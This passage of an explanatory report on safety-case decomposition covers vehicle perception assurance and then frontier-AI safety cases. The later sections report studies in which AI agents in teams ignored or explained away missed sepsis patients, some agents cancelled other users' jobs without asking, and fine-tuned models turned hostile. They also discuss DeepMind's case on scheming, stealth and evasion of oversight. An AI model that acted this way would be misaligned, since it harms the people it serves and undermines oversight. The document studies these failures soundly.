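They also judge, for every link in the argument, how far to believe the conclusion if its support is true and how far to believe it if its support is false. Both terms of the formula for doubt about a side-claim can therefore apply. But in their worked example they assume that the conclusion is false whenever its support is false, which again removes the second term.

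In the example, three pieces of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give the top claim a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Complete belief in all the evidence would raise belief in the top claim only to 0.86, because Herd and colleagues give each link an uncertainty of 0.05. A reviewer can therefore see how much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the reasoning and how much from the evidence.

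*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a related method that revises the confidence figures while the system is running. Both methods depend on someone supplying sensible numbers, and a large case needs many of them because each link requires two judgments. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules for combining claims assume independent evidence, an assumption real arguments often violate, for instance when several measurements come from the same dataset or AI model.

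## Trained components inside engineered systems

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that a car will brake for pedestrians. The car has a camera, a detector that finds people in the camera's images, a tracker that follows them from one image to the next, a planner that decides when to brake, and the brakes. Most of these parts have a written design. But the detector is a neural network that the carmaker trained on labelled photographs. Nobody has written down what a pedestrian looks like, so the detector has no full specification for the carmaker to split into smaller requirements.

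Engineers can still set targets for the detector's output, though the targets may not capture everything they want. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) start from a requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing should identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. This becomes a rule that the boxes the detector draws round people may be at most 10% larger than the smallest boxes that fit. The detector must also recognise that a person is present with an accuracy of at least 93%.

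An accuracy figure like this is an average over a set of test images, while the claim about the car covers every street it drives down. If night images make up 5% of the test set, a detector that misses pedestrians in 1% of frames overall might miss them in 0.5% of frames by day and 10.5% at night. Anyone who relied on the average would underestimate the miss rate at night by a factor of about ten. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients, so its average accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy for women. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, even though reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph.

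### Misses in a row

One missed frame rarely matters, because the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later. Suppose the car fails to brake only if the detector misses a pedestrian in all ten frames of an encounter. Even if we know that it misses 1% of frames, the failure rate depends on how the misses follow one another:

| Pattern of misses | Chance of missing all ten frames | Failures in a million encounters |
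|---|---|---|
| Each frame is independent | 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰ | Almost certainly none |
| After one miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time | 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about one in 260 | About 3,900 |
| A miss lasts for the whole encounter | 0.01, or one in 100 | 10,000 |

The detector would get the same score in all three cases on a test that only counts frames. Independence is the least plausible of the three, because consecutive frames are nearly the same picture. If the detector fails on a dark coat against a dark hedge in one frame, it will probably fail again a tenth of a second later.

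In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a detector is right in 80% of frames, and the car decides whether a pedestrian is present by majority vote over several frames. If errors were independent across five frames, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. If each error lasted for all five frames, the majority would be right only 80% of the time. The example needs a side-claim about the independence of errors between frames, but doesn't include one.

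The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the overall detection rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a system whose tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle in more frames made collisions rarer only up to about 75% of frames, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. Testers can therefore learn more from how long detection takes than from the overall rate. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a system that detected every red light in its test data within 1.6 seconds, from at least 80 metres away, and an engineer can compare those figures with the car's stopping distance.

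Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) complain in *The missing link* that safety cases for automated cars tend to omit the argument connecting a detector's performance to the car's safety. They take two sample claims from the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues. One is that a car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The templates don't show how the second figure affects the first.

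To fill this gap, Salay and colleagues split crashes by the sequences of mistakes that cause them. For instance, a car waiting to turn left might miss an oncoming vehicle for long enough to start the turn. The assurance argument has to put upper limits on how often the situation arises, how often the sequence of mistakes occurs and how often a crash follows, and show that no dangerous sequence is missing. Further splits separate conditions that affect perception and end in error rates for single frames, which testers can measure. However, getting from single frames back to sequences requires a claim about how likely one miss is to follow another. Without that claim, the only safe upper limit on the rate of ten misses in a row is the rate of a single miss.

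The argument also assumes that every other part of the car works as designed, and it needs that design to be safe.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's records:

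| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the system plans to steer round it |
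| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, so it would have scored well on a test that counted missed detections. But whenever the system changed her label, the software that predicted her path discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them.

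Once the system detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over, but the system gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the system planned only a gradual slowdown.

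The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system disabled it because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, but the operator looked up about one second before impact. The previous autumn, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. It recorded the operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings.

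Some of these decisions look reasonable if the rest of the system is reliable. A delay before braking may be acceptable if the operator is alert, and an occasional lapse by the operator may be acceptable if the car can brake for itself. Anyone who split the safety claim into subclaims about detection, prediction, braking and supervision would have had to check that each part would work despite the others' weaknesses.

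*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies Leveson's view of accidents to AI and argues that good scores for a model do not establish safety. The Tempe crash was partly due to failures of individual parts, since the system mislabelled the woman and the operator was not watching the road. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. But Uber made many of its fixes outside the detector. It made the path predictor keep an object's history when its label changed, removed the delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

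### Splitting by stages of development

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, splits the claim about a trained component mainly by the stages of its development. The first of its six stages sets the scope, by recording the safety requirements that the system's engineers have given the component. Each of the other five leaves the developers with a side-claim to support:

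| Stage | Main subclaims | Side-claim to support |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The model's requirements express what the system needs from it, and the model meets them | The system's engineers gave the component the right safety requirements |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The data cover every condition that affects the component |
| Learning | The developers chose a suitable model, tuned it properly and tested it | Their tests would have exposed a bad choice |
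| Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers did not use | The test data and equipment represent real operation |
| Deployment | The component works in the finished system, which tolerates its mistakes | The engineers foresaw the important mistakes and tested the important situations |

AMLAS states the first side-claim as an assumption, to be supported in the safety case for the whole system. In Tempe, the missing requirement was that a pedestrian's label should stay the same, or that the path predictor should cope when the label changed. If the system's engineers had not thought of this, the developers of the detector could have met every requirement they were given. AMLAS offers some protection, because developers who follow it analyse the model's outputs for new kinds of failure and report them to the system's engineers.

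AMLAS attaches the arguments about data and learning to the main argument as reasons for confidence in it, not as ordinary subclaims. They are rather like the confidence items that Rushby criticises. But a good test result supports the claim about the car only if the test images represent real roads, so the claim that they do should be part of the main argument.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence. Carmakers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles published by ISO in December 2024. It too is organised around a life cycle, and it includes guidance on assurance arguments.

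### Guards around a trained sensor

Bloomfield and colleagues use an architecture split instead. One subclaim is about a sensor that contains the trained model, another is about guards that detect when the sensor may be unreliable, and a third is about recovery actions, such as slowing down. In their example, the guards and recovery actions are conventional software, which engineers can check by established methods.

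Three kinds of guard can monitor a trained component. An environmental guard looks for conditions unlike those in the training data, such as poor light. A health guard might change an input image slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. A behaviour guard checks that values stay within a plausible range, which is hard when nobody can say exactly what normal behaviour is.

The side-claim is that the sensor, guards and recovery actions together keep the system safe. This holds only if the guards detect dangerous errors early enough for recovery to work and do not fail for the same reasons as the sensor. A guard that relies on the same foggy image as the detector may miss the same pedestrian. Making guards more sensitive can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for every shadow may be hit from behind. Uber used a one-second delay to try to prevent such unnecessary manoeuvres.

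The claim about the sensor also splits in two, into confidence from how the team developed the sensor and confidence from real and simulated trials. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the side-claim that combines the two as "extremely important and technically challenging". For example, if a team trains and tests a detector in the same simulator, a mistake in how the simulator draws pedestrians undermines both sources of confidence.

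### Contracts that start from the controller

The detector has no written design, but the controller that uses its output usually does. Engineers can work out how inaccurate the controller's inputs can be before the system becomes unsafe, and use that limit as the detector's contract. For example, if a cruise controller keeps a safe gap whenever its distance estimate is within 2 metres of the truth, the contract requires the detector's error to be at most 2 metres.

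*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automates this for an aeroplane that uses a camera to stay on a taxiway. The method first checks that the controller is safe with perfect perception. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states to find the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the aeroplane safe. Because the assumption describes sequences, it can allow an occasional error but exclude a long run of errors.

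Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the neural network satisfies this assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely enough. They propose checking the network's estimates during operation instead. But a monitor that receives only the estimates can't compare them with the aeroplane's true position, so it may have to reject some harmless sequences of estimates. The designers also need a safe response to a rejection, such as stopping.

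Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use "perception contracts", which have two conditions. Write x for the true state of the car and its surroundings, R for a set of safe states, and M(x) for the set of estimates that the contract allows in state x. For every x in R:

- Conformance: the detector's estimate is in M(x), whatever the weather and lighting within the stated limits.
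- Correctness: if the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the next state is also in R.

If the car starts in R and both conditions hold, we can show by mathematical induction that it stays in R. Engineers can often prove correctness, because it involves only the controller and the vehicle. They usually have to test conformance on a sample of data, so most of the doubt about the detector concerns conformance.

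Miao and colleagues also use this idea to correct errors while the car is moving. Given an estimate, their method works out which true states could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest. If the estimate is 30 metres but the true distance could be anywhere from 24 to 33, the controller assumes 24. In simulation, the correction made 33 of 45 previously unsafe cruise-control scenarios safe, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to imperfect conformance. The sets of possible states came from a second trained neural network, which could leave out the true state.

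Another option is to narrow the claim. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, look for the conditions in which an aircraft can land safely using vision, and in which a drone can fly safely through a series of gates. Their method can also identify conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun. The safety claim could then exclude those conditions, as long as somebody prevents the aircraft from landing in them.

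A contract that holds in one environment may fail in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore treat two probabilities separately. They build a model that allows a range of error rates for the perception system and calculate the lowest probability of safe behaviour within that range. They then use data from a new environment to estimate the probability that the model still applies there. If the model gives at least a 99% chance of safety and has a 90% chance of applying, the overall chance of safety is at least about 89%. So far they have tested the method on an artificial navigation task and a simple simulation of a car climbing a hill.

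Much published work does not state what it assumes about perception. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on systems that combine software with physical machinery, found that papers stated these assumptions less often with safety guarantees than with guarantees of feasibility or performance. Assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout. A proof that a controller is safe may therefore depend on an unstated assumption that its sensing is accurate.

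### Retraining

Improving one trained component can make the next one worse. Suppose a detector always draws boxes 10% taller than the pedestrians in them, and a second model learns to estimate distance from those boxes, correcting for the extra height. If the developers then retrain the detector so that its boxes fit exactly, the second model will still make the correction. It will estimate that a pedestrian 30 metres away is 33 metres away, and the car may brake too late.

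*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the usual benefit of contracts to such updates: if the new component meets the old contracts, engineers need not verify the whole system again. But the contract here is incomplete. Both versions of the detector meet the rule that a box may be up to 10% too large, but the distance model relies on the boxes being too large by a constant amount.

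The same problem arises when engineers replace the controller. The existing argument about the detector remains valid if the new controller can safely handle every input that the old one could. A controller that tolerates distance errors of 3 metres can replace one that tolerates 2, but one that tolerates only 1 metre needs a new argument. *Safe AI* (2022) states this condition formally but prints it the wrong way round, so the printed version would accept the less tolerant controller.

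Some neural networks are trained to output a confidence score, and a guard can intervene when the score falls below a threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this score is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing and set it again after any change to the model.

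## General-purpose AI: published safety cases and groups of agents

The pedestrian detector in a car has one job, and engineers can work out from the rest of the car how well it must do it. A general-purpose AI model, such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, may write software for one person and answer medical questions for another. Nobody can list everything it does and write a subclaim about each item. People who write safety cases for these models therefore divide other things, such as the outcomes they want to prevent or the abilities a model would need to cause them.

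### A framework in six steps

One of the first detailed proposals came from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They modelled it partly on FMEA, and it has six steps:

1. Define everything the developers want to deploy, and where. This "macrosystem" may include millions of copies of a model, along with the software and people around them.
2. Replace "it will not cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific unacceptable outcomes, such as someone using the system to develop weapons of mass destruction.
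3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that companies with permission to retrain the model will keep to the terms of service.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems, such as a model together with a program that monitors its outputs.
5. Show that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Show that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one either.

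Listing unacceptable outcomes is a split over hazards, and dividing the macrosystem is a split over components. Component splits often leave out interactions, so it helps that this framework covers interactions in a separate step. But that step is enormous, because a million copies of a model form about 500 billion pairs, and larger groups can interact too. Developers would have to sort the interactions into kinds and would then need a side-claim that no kind is missing.

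The risk from each subsystem must also be very low. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If a macrosystem has 1,000 subsystems and the developers simply add up their risks, the average risk per subsystem can be at most one in a million, and even that leaves no allowance for risks from interactions between subsystems.

For each subsystem, developers can argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability and move down this list as models became more capable. In an inability argument, a red team (people who look for ways a system could do harm) lists strategies for causing the unacceptable outcomes. The team then designs simpler "proxy tasks" that anyone able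 to carry out those strategies could also do, and shows that the model fails these tasks even after being trained on them.

Clymer and colleagues admit that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so their side-claim is only that the team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at finding them. This is easier to support than a claim that the list is complete. It is still hard to support, because a red team has a few people and a deadline, while a popular model has millions of users, and only one of them has to find a strategy the team missed.

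### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It relies on two abilities that a scheming model would supposedly need. One is stealth as good as that of the most skilled people. The other is basic situational awareness, which means roughly that the model understands what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge. Write H for severe harm through scheming, S for the stealth and A for the awareness. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

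H → S ∧ A

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

Here ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The argument is valid because if the harm needs both abilities and the model lacks at least one, the harm cannot happen.

The argument also seems to have a backup, since the tests of awareness can still support the conclusion if the tests of stealth turn out to be worthless. But in both sets of tests, the testers gave the model proxy tasks and inferred from its failures that it lacked the ability. Anything that makes such failures misleading could undermine both sets at once.

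The reviewers mainly doubt that harm needs both abilities. They argue that a model with only one could still cause severe harm, partly because its surroundings might make up for the other. A model does not have to work out where it is running, for example, if its instructions already contain that information. What the tests have to show depends on who is right:

| What severe harm requires | What the tests have to show |
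|---|---|
| Both stealth and awareness | The model lacks at least one |
| Either one | The model lacks both |
| Neither | No test of these two abilities is enough |

The reviewers recommend changing "or" to "and", so that the case must show that the model lacks both abilities. This change is enough for the middle row but not for the bottom one, where the reviewers also found paths to harm. For example, if an employee gives a model far more access than its task needs, the model might do great damage by mistake, without hiding anything or understanding its situation.

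They support this with two accidents that did not involve AI. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary oversight failed to stop a mistake that nobody had tried to hide. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as the financial threshold for severe harm.

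Neither accident involved scheming, so neither refutes a claim about scheming alone. However, the top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. (A misaligned model is one whose aims differ from its developers' intentions.) The reviewers would either narrow this claim or add branches for the other ways a misaligned model could cause harm.

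DeepMind set a high bar for stealth by analogy with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill. This depends on the side-claim that oversight works at least as well on AI as on people. The reviewers found no evidence for this, and DeepMind had noted reasons for doubt, such as how fast AI works and how much code it can produce for people to check. The reviewers suggest lowering the bar or supplying evidence about how well the oversight works.

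### What the tests covered

DeepMind's paper divides situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about AI models and the settings they run in, being able to use those facts to achieve something, and seeking new information. The reviewers found no argument that the tests cover all three. Nine of the 11 tests examined much the same thing, namely whether the model would notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They recommend a wider set, including some that let a model build up knowledge over several sessions.

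The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim, and that two gave weak evidence against it. They concluded that the results are moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably do what the tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

This gap exists partly because the testers mostly examined the model by itself. To work out what the case was about, the reviewers drew their own diagram of a deployed system. The model is one of its eleven components, which also include memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the work. A model that forgets everything between sessions may learn little about its surroundings, but the same model with a permanent memory could learn much more. This casts doubt on the side-claim that the system lacks any ability the model lacks. DeepMind could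 repair the argument by testing the whole system or by limiting the claim to the model.

### Splitting by path to harm

Two people involved in that review later worked on *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a customer could use DeepMind's case. The customer is an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The paper treats DeepMind's case like the evidence a supplier provides with a component.

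DeepMind's claim did not suit this purpose because it is about harm on a huge scale, while RobotCorp cannot accept a single death or a loss of more than $10 million. The claim also relies on oversight inside Google, which customers who buy access to the model do not get. In contract terms, the component has an assumption that its new environment does not satisfy. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply component safety cases that state such assumptions openly, as suppliers in the railway and car industries do.

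They were also surprised that DeepMind had not shown that every path to harm needs both stealth and situational awareness. Safety engineers usually list the paths first and then decide what would block each one. No one had supported the claim that situational awareness has exactly three parts. Even if the tests had covered all three, the list might have left out a fourth.

RobotCorp's case therefore splits the claim by path to harm. Its parent claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Half of this allowance goes to harm that involves human malice, and the rest is shared equally between the agent's mistakes and its scheming:

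1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

The side-claim is that every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch, so that the probabilities can be added. To prevent double counting, a scenario with several causes goes to the branch that matches its main cause, but somebody still has to identify that cause. If a criminal exploits a mistake that the agent made, the team working on malice and the team working on mistakes may each leave the scenario to the other. Barrett and colleagues record a defeater, which is that nobody has tested the rule on mixed scenarios. They also compared the case with British guidance on dishonest employees and found that the case had overlooked some harms that people and AI might cause together.

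Most of RobotCorp's case does not exist yet. The branches about malice and mistakes refer to other safety cases that nobody has written, and nobody has collected the evidence for the new safeguards. Barrett and colleagues also did not derive the figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything. They eventually changed the decision the case was meant to support, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on safeguards and evidence.

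### Hazards in the organisation and in development

A safety case that concentrates on a model's abilities can miss hazards in the organisation that uses the model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies Leveson's method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI research assistant inside an AI company. Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards and analysed the possible causes of four unsafe commands.

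Some of these causes were technical, such as a software fault that makes a command fail when nothing confirms whether it worked. Others were organisational. For example, security staff might want to shut the system down but lack the authority to overrule managers who want to finish an important project. A shutdown mechanism that works perfectly could then still not be used in time. This defeats a side-claim that the only hazards are failures of the AI or its monitors.

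Mylius proposes building the tree of claims directly from the analysis. The top claim splits into the losses to be prevented, each loss into hazards, each hazard into unsafe commands, and each unsafe command into the scenarios that could produce it, with a safeguard for each scenario at the bottom. A reviewer can then trace any safeguard back to the loss it is supposed to prevent. But the tree still depends on the diagram of who gives commands to whom, so a contractor left out of that diagram will be missing from every level of the tree.

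It is hard to tell from this exercise how much STPA adds. The sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Mylius does cite a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects that had contributed to at least four major service incidents.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue more broadly, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that safety cases for advanced AI take their name from other industries but not enough of their practice. They say too many are arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. Engineers do test whether aircraft can withstand bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions they made while designing it.

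Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal for a separate safety case covering pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They doubt the side-claim that people can assess the stages separately, because the decisions at each stage affect the others. They call for a single risk assessment that begins before development and continues until the system is retired. A developer worried about a model's knowledge of biological weapons could then change the training, instead of only testing for that knowledge at the end.

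Separate cases might still work if each one specified the state of the model at the point where the next case begins, but this would be difficult. Developers can record the data and methods they used in pretraining, but not everything the model learned.

### Safe agents that are unsafe together

More and more developers connect several AI agents, each with its own tools. Suppose a hospital has one agent that can read patients' records but cannot send anything outside, and another that can publish pages on the hospital's website but cannot read the records. Neither can publish a patient's record by itself, but they can do so together if an engineer lets them exchange files.

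Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces this problem to three abilities. Call reading the records u₁, publishing pages u₂, and publishing the records f, which is forbidden. There is one rule: anyone with both u₁ and u₂ also has f. The "closure" of a set of abilities is everything that can be reached from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. In this example:

- The closure of {u₁} is {u₁}, so the first agent is safe.
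- The closure of {u₂} is {u₂}, so the second agent is safe.
- The closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}, so the pair is not safe.

This defeats the side-claim that a group cannot do something forbidden if none of its members can. The side-claim would be true if every rule needed only one ability, because any chain of rules leading to f would start from a single ability, and any agent with that ability could reach f alone. So an author who uses this split has to show that no forbidden ability depends on a combination of abilities spread across several agents.

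Spera describes the theorem as the first formal proof of its kind for AI systems, but concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians and computer scientists have long known about rules that apply only when several conditions hold together, and security engineers have spent decades dealing with people who combine harmless permissions to gain dangerous ones.

Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded AI tasks involved joint dependencies, in which some step needed two or more things at once, as when a travel agent needs both a flight and a hotel booking before issuing an itinerary. The figure does not measure harms or dangerous combinations, but it shows that such dependencies are common in practice, so authors cannot assume that there are none.

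Spera's proposed repair is to work out the smallest dangerous combinations of abilities in advance and reject any group whose pooled abilities include one of them. The list of combinations can be very long. If a forbidden act needs one ability from each of 20 pairs, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. A program can check a group without the list by calculating the closure of the group's pooled abilities, which is quick even for large groups.

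Both checks depend on a complete list of abilities and rules. An engineer can list the hospital agents' permissions, but nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model can do. The checks also cover only what agents can do, so a group with no forbidden abilities might pass and still cause harm by using its permitted ones badly.

### Teams with a common goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a team of AI agents makes the same choices as one agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

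The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could achieve both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, while $1,000 per patient is enough to treat only 14 of the 100 people.

In each team, a manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmers, who could not message each other. On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the average share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, or roughly 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

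These results defeat the side-claim that a team will act safely if its model acts safely alone. They do not show that teams become less safe as models improve, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task. A developer also cannot use the gap on one task to predict the gap on the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program and see how many patients it missed. When they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Each programmer could complete its own module correctly while nobody took responsibility for the patients. Kelly warned of the same problem in modular safety cases, where two teams may each leave an objective to the other.

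Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat, reviews of each programmer's work, and reviews that specifically asked about the safety of the whole system, but none of these repairs worked reliably. In the most reliable repair, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Teams with both did about as well as single agents. A safety lead without the document helped less consistently.

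In an assurance case, this repair would add a subclaim that a named agent is responsible for the safety of the whole system and has the power to fix it. The evidence so far is limited because all five models came from one company, and the sepsis task forced a choice that a real hospital would try to avoid by finding more money. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal but might not be in other settings.

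### Agents that serve different people

Agents may also work for different people who share something, such as a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each person had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives results for three of the settings, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. The agents in these teams could message each other.

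| Setting | Score | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Programmers sharing limited testing time before a software release | Value of the changes released, as a share of the best possible | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Patients booking at a full clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |

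In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator satisfied one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

These scores measure how well a group does rather than how much harm it causes, although an urgent patient missing a deadline is close to harm. They defeat the side-claim that people will do well as a group if each has a capable agent. In the computing setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. When teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some agents from other companies acted too freely, often cancelling or cutting back other people's jobs without asking.

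Better communication would not have solved the problem at the clinic. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams often failed to book the patient in time, but in 80% of those failures one agent had all the facts by the end. Across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% when they could not message each other and 69.5% in matched runs where they could.

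Each setting needed its own repair. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader instructed to rank jobs by value, and groups of four and eight then outperformed the coordinator. For the software release, telling Opus 5 agents which changes mattered most was enough. At the clinic, agents received instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. This raised the scores to 95.3% and 91.8%, though the coordinator in the comparison did not have these instructions. An author could not assume that a repair that worked at the clinic would work for a shared budget.

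Identical agents can do badly as a group even when their goals don't conflict. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the group's average loss arose because agents with the same information tended to make the same choice, much as related models make the same mistakes.

### Retraining in one domain

An author might also split a claim by domain, with one subclaim about a model's behaviour in programming, another about medicine, and so on. A company that then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small set of examples) to improve its programming might repeat only the programming tests. This relies on the side-claim that fine-tuning in one domain leaves the model's behaviour in the others unchanged.

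Jan Betley and colleagues report a counterexample in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a small, selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect largely disappeared when the people in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change, and its apparent purpose seems to have mattered.

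Betley and colleagues left a full explanation to later work. Researchers at OpenAI have since found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo the effect. But someone has to notice the effect before trying this, and a company that repeats only its programming tests probably won't. RobotCorp's case more cautiously requires a new assessment after any change to the model, its permissions or the software around it, before the agent can add code to the company's products again. If the argument is split by domain, that assessment would have to cover every domain, including those nobody meant to change.

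## Finding the gaps in a decomposition step

People often learn only after an accident that a list was incomplete or that sound parts did not fit together. To catch the gap earlier, someone has to doubt a step that looks complete, and the doubt has to stay visible until someone deals with it. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers do this by attaching doubts, called defeaters, to the argument.

### Following one doubt through a case

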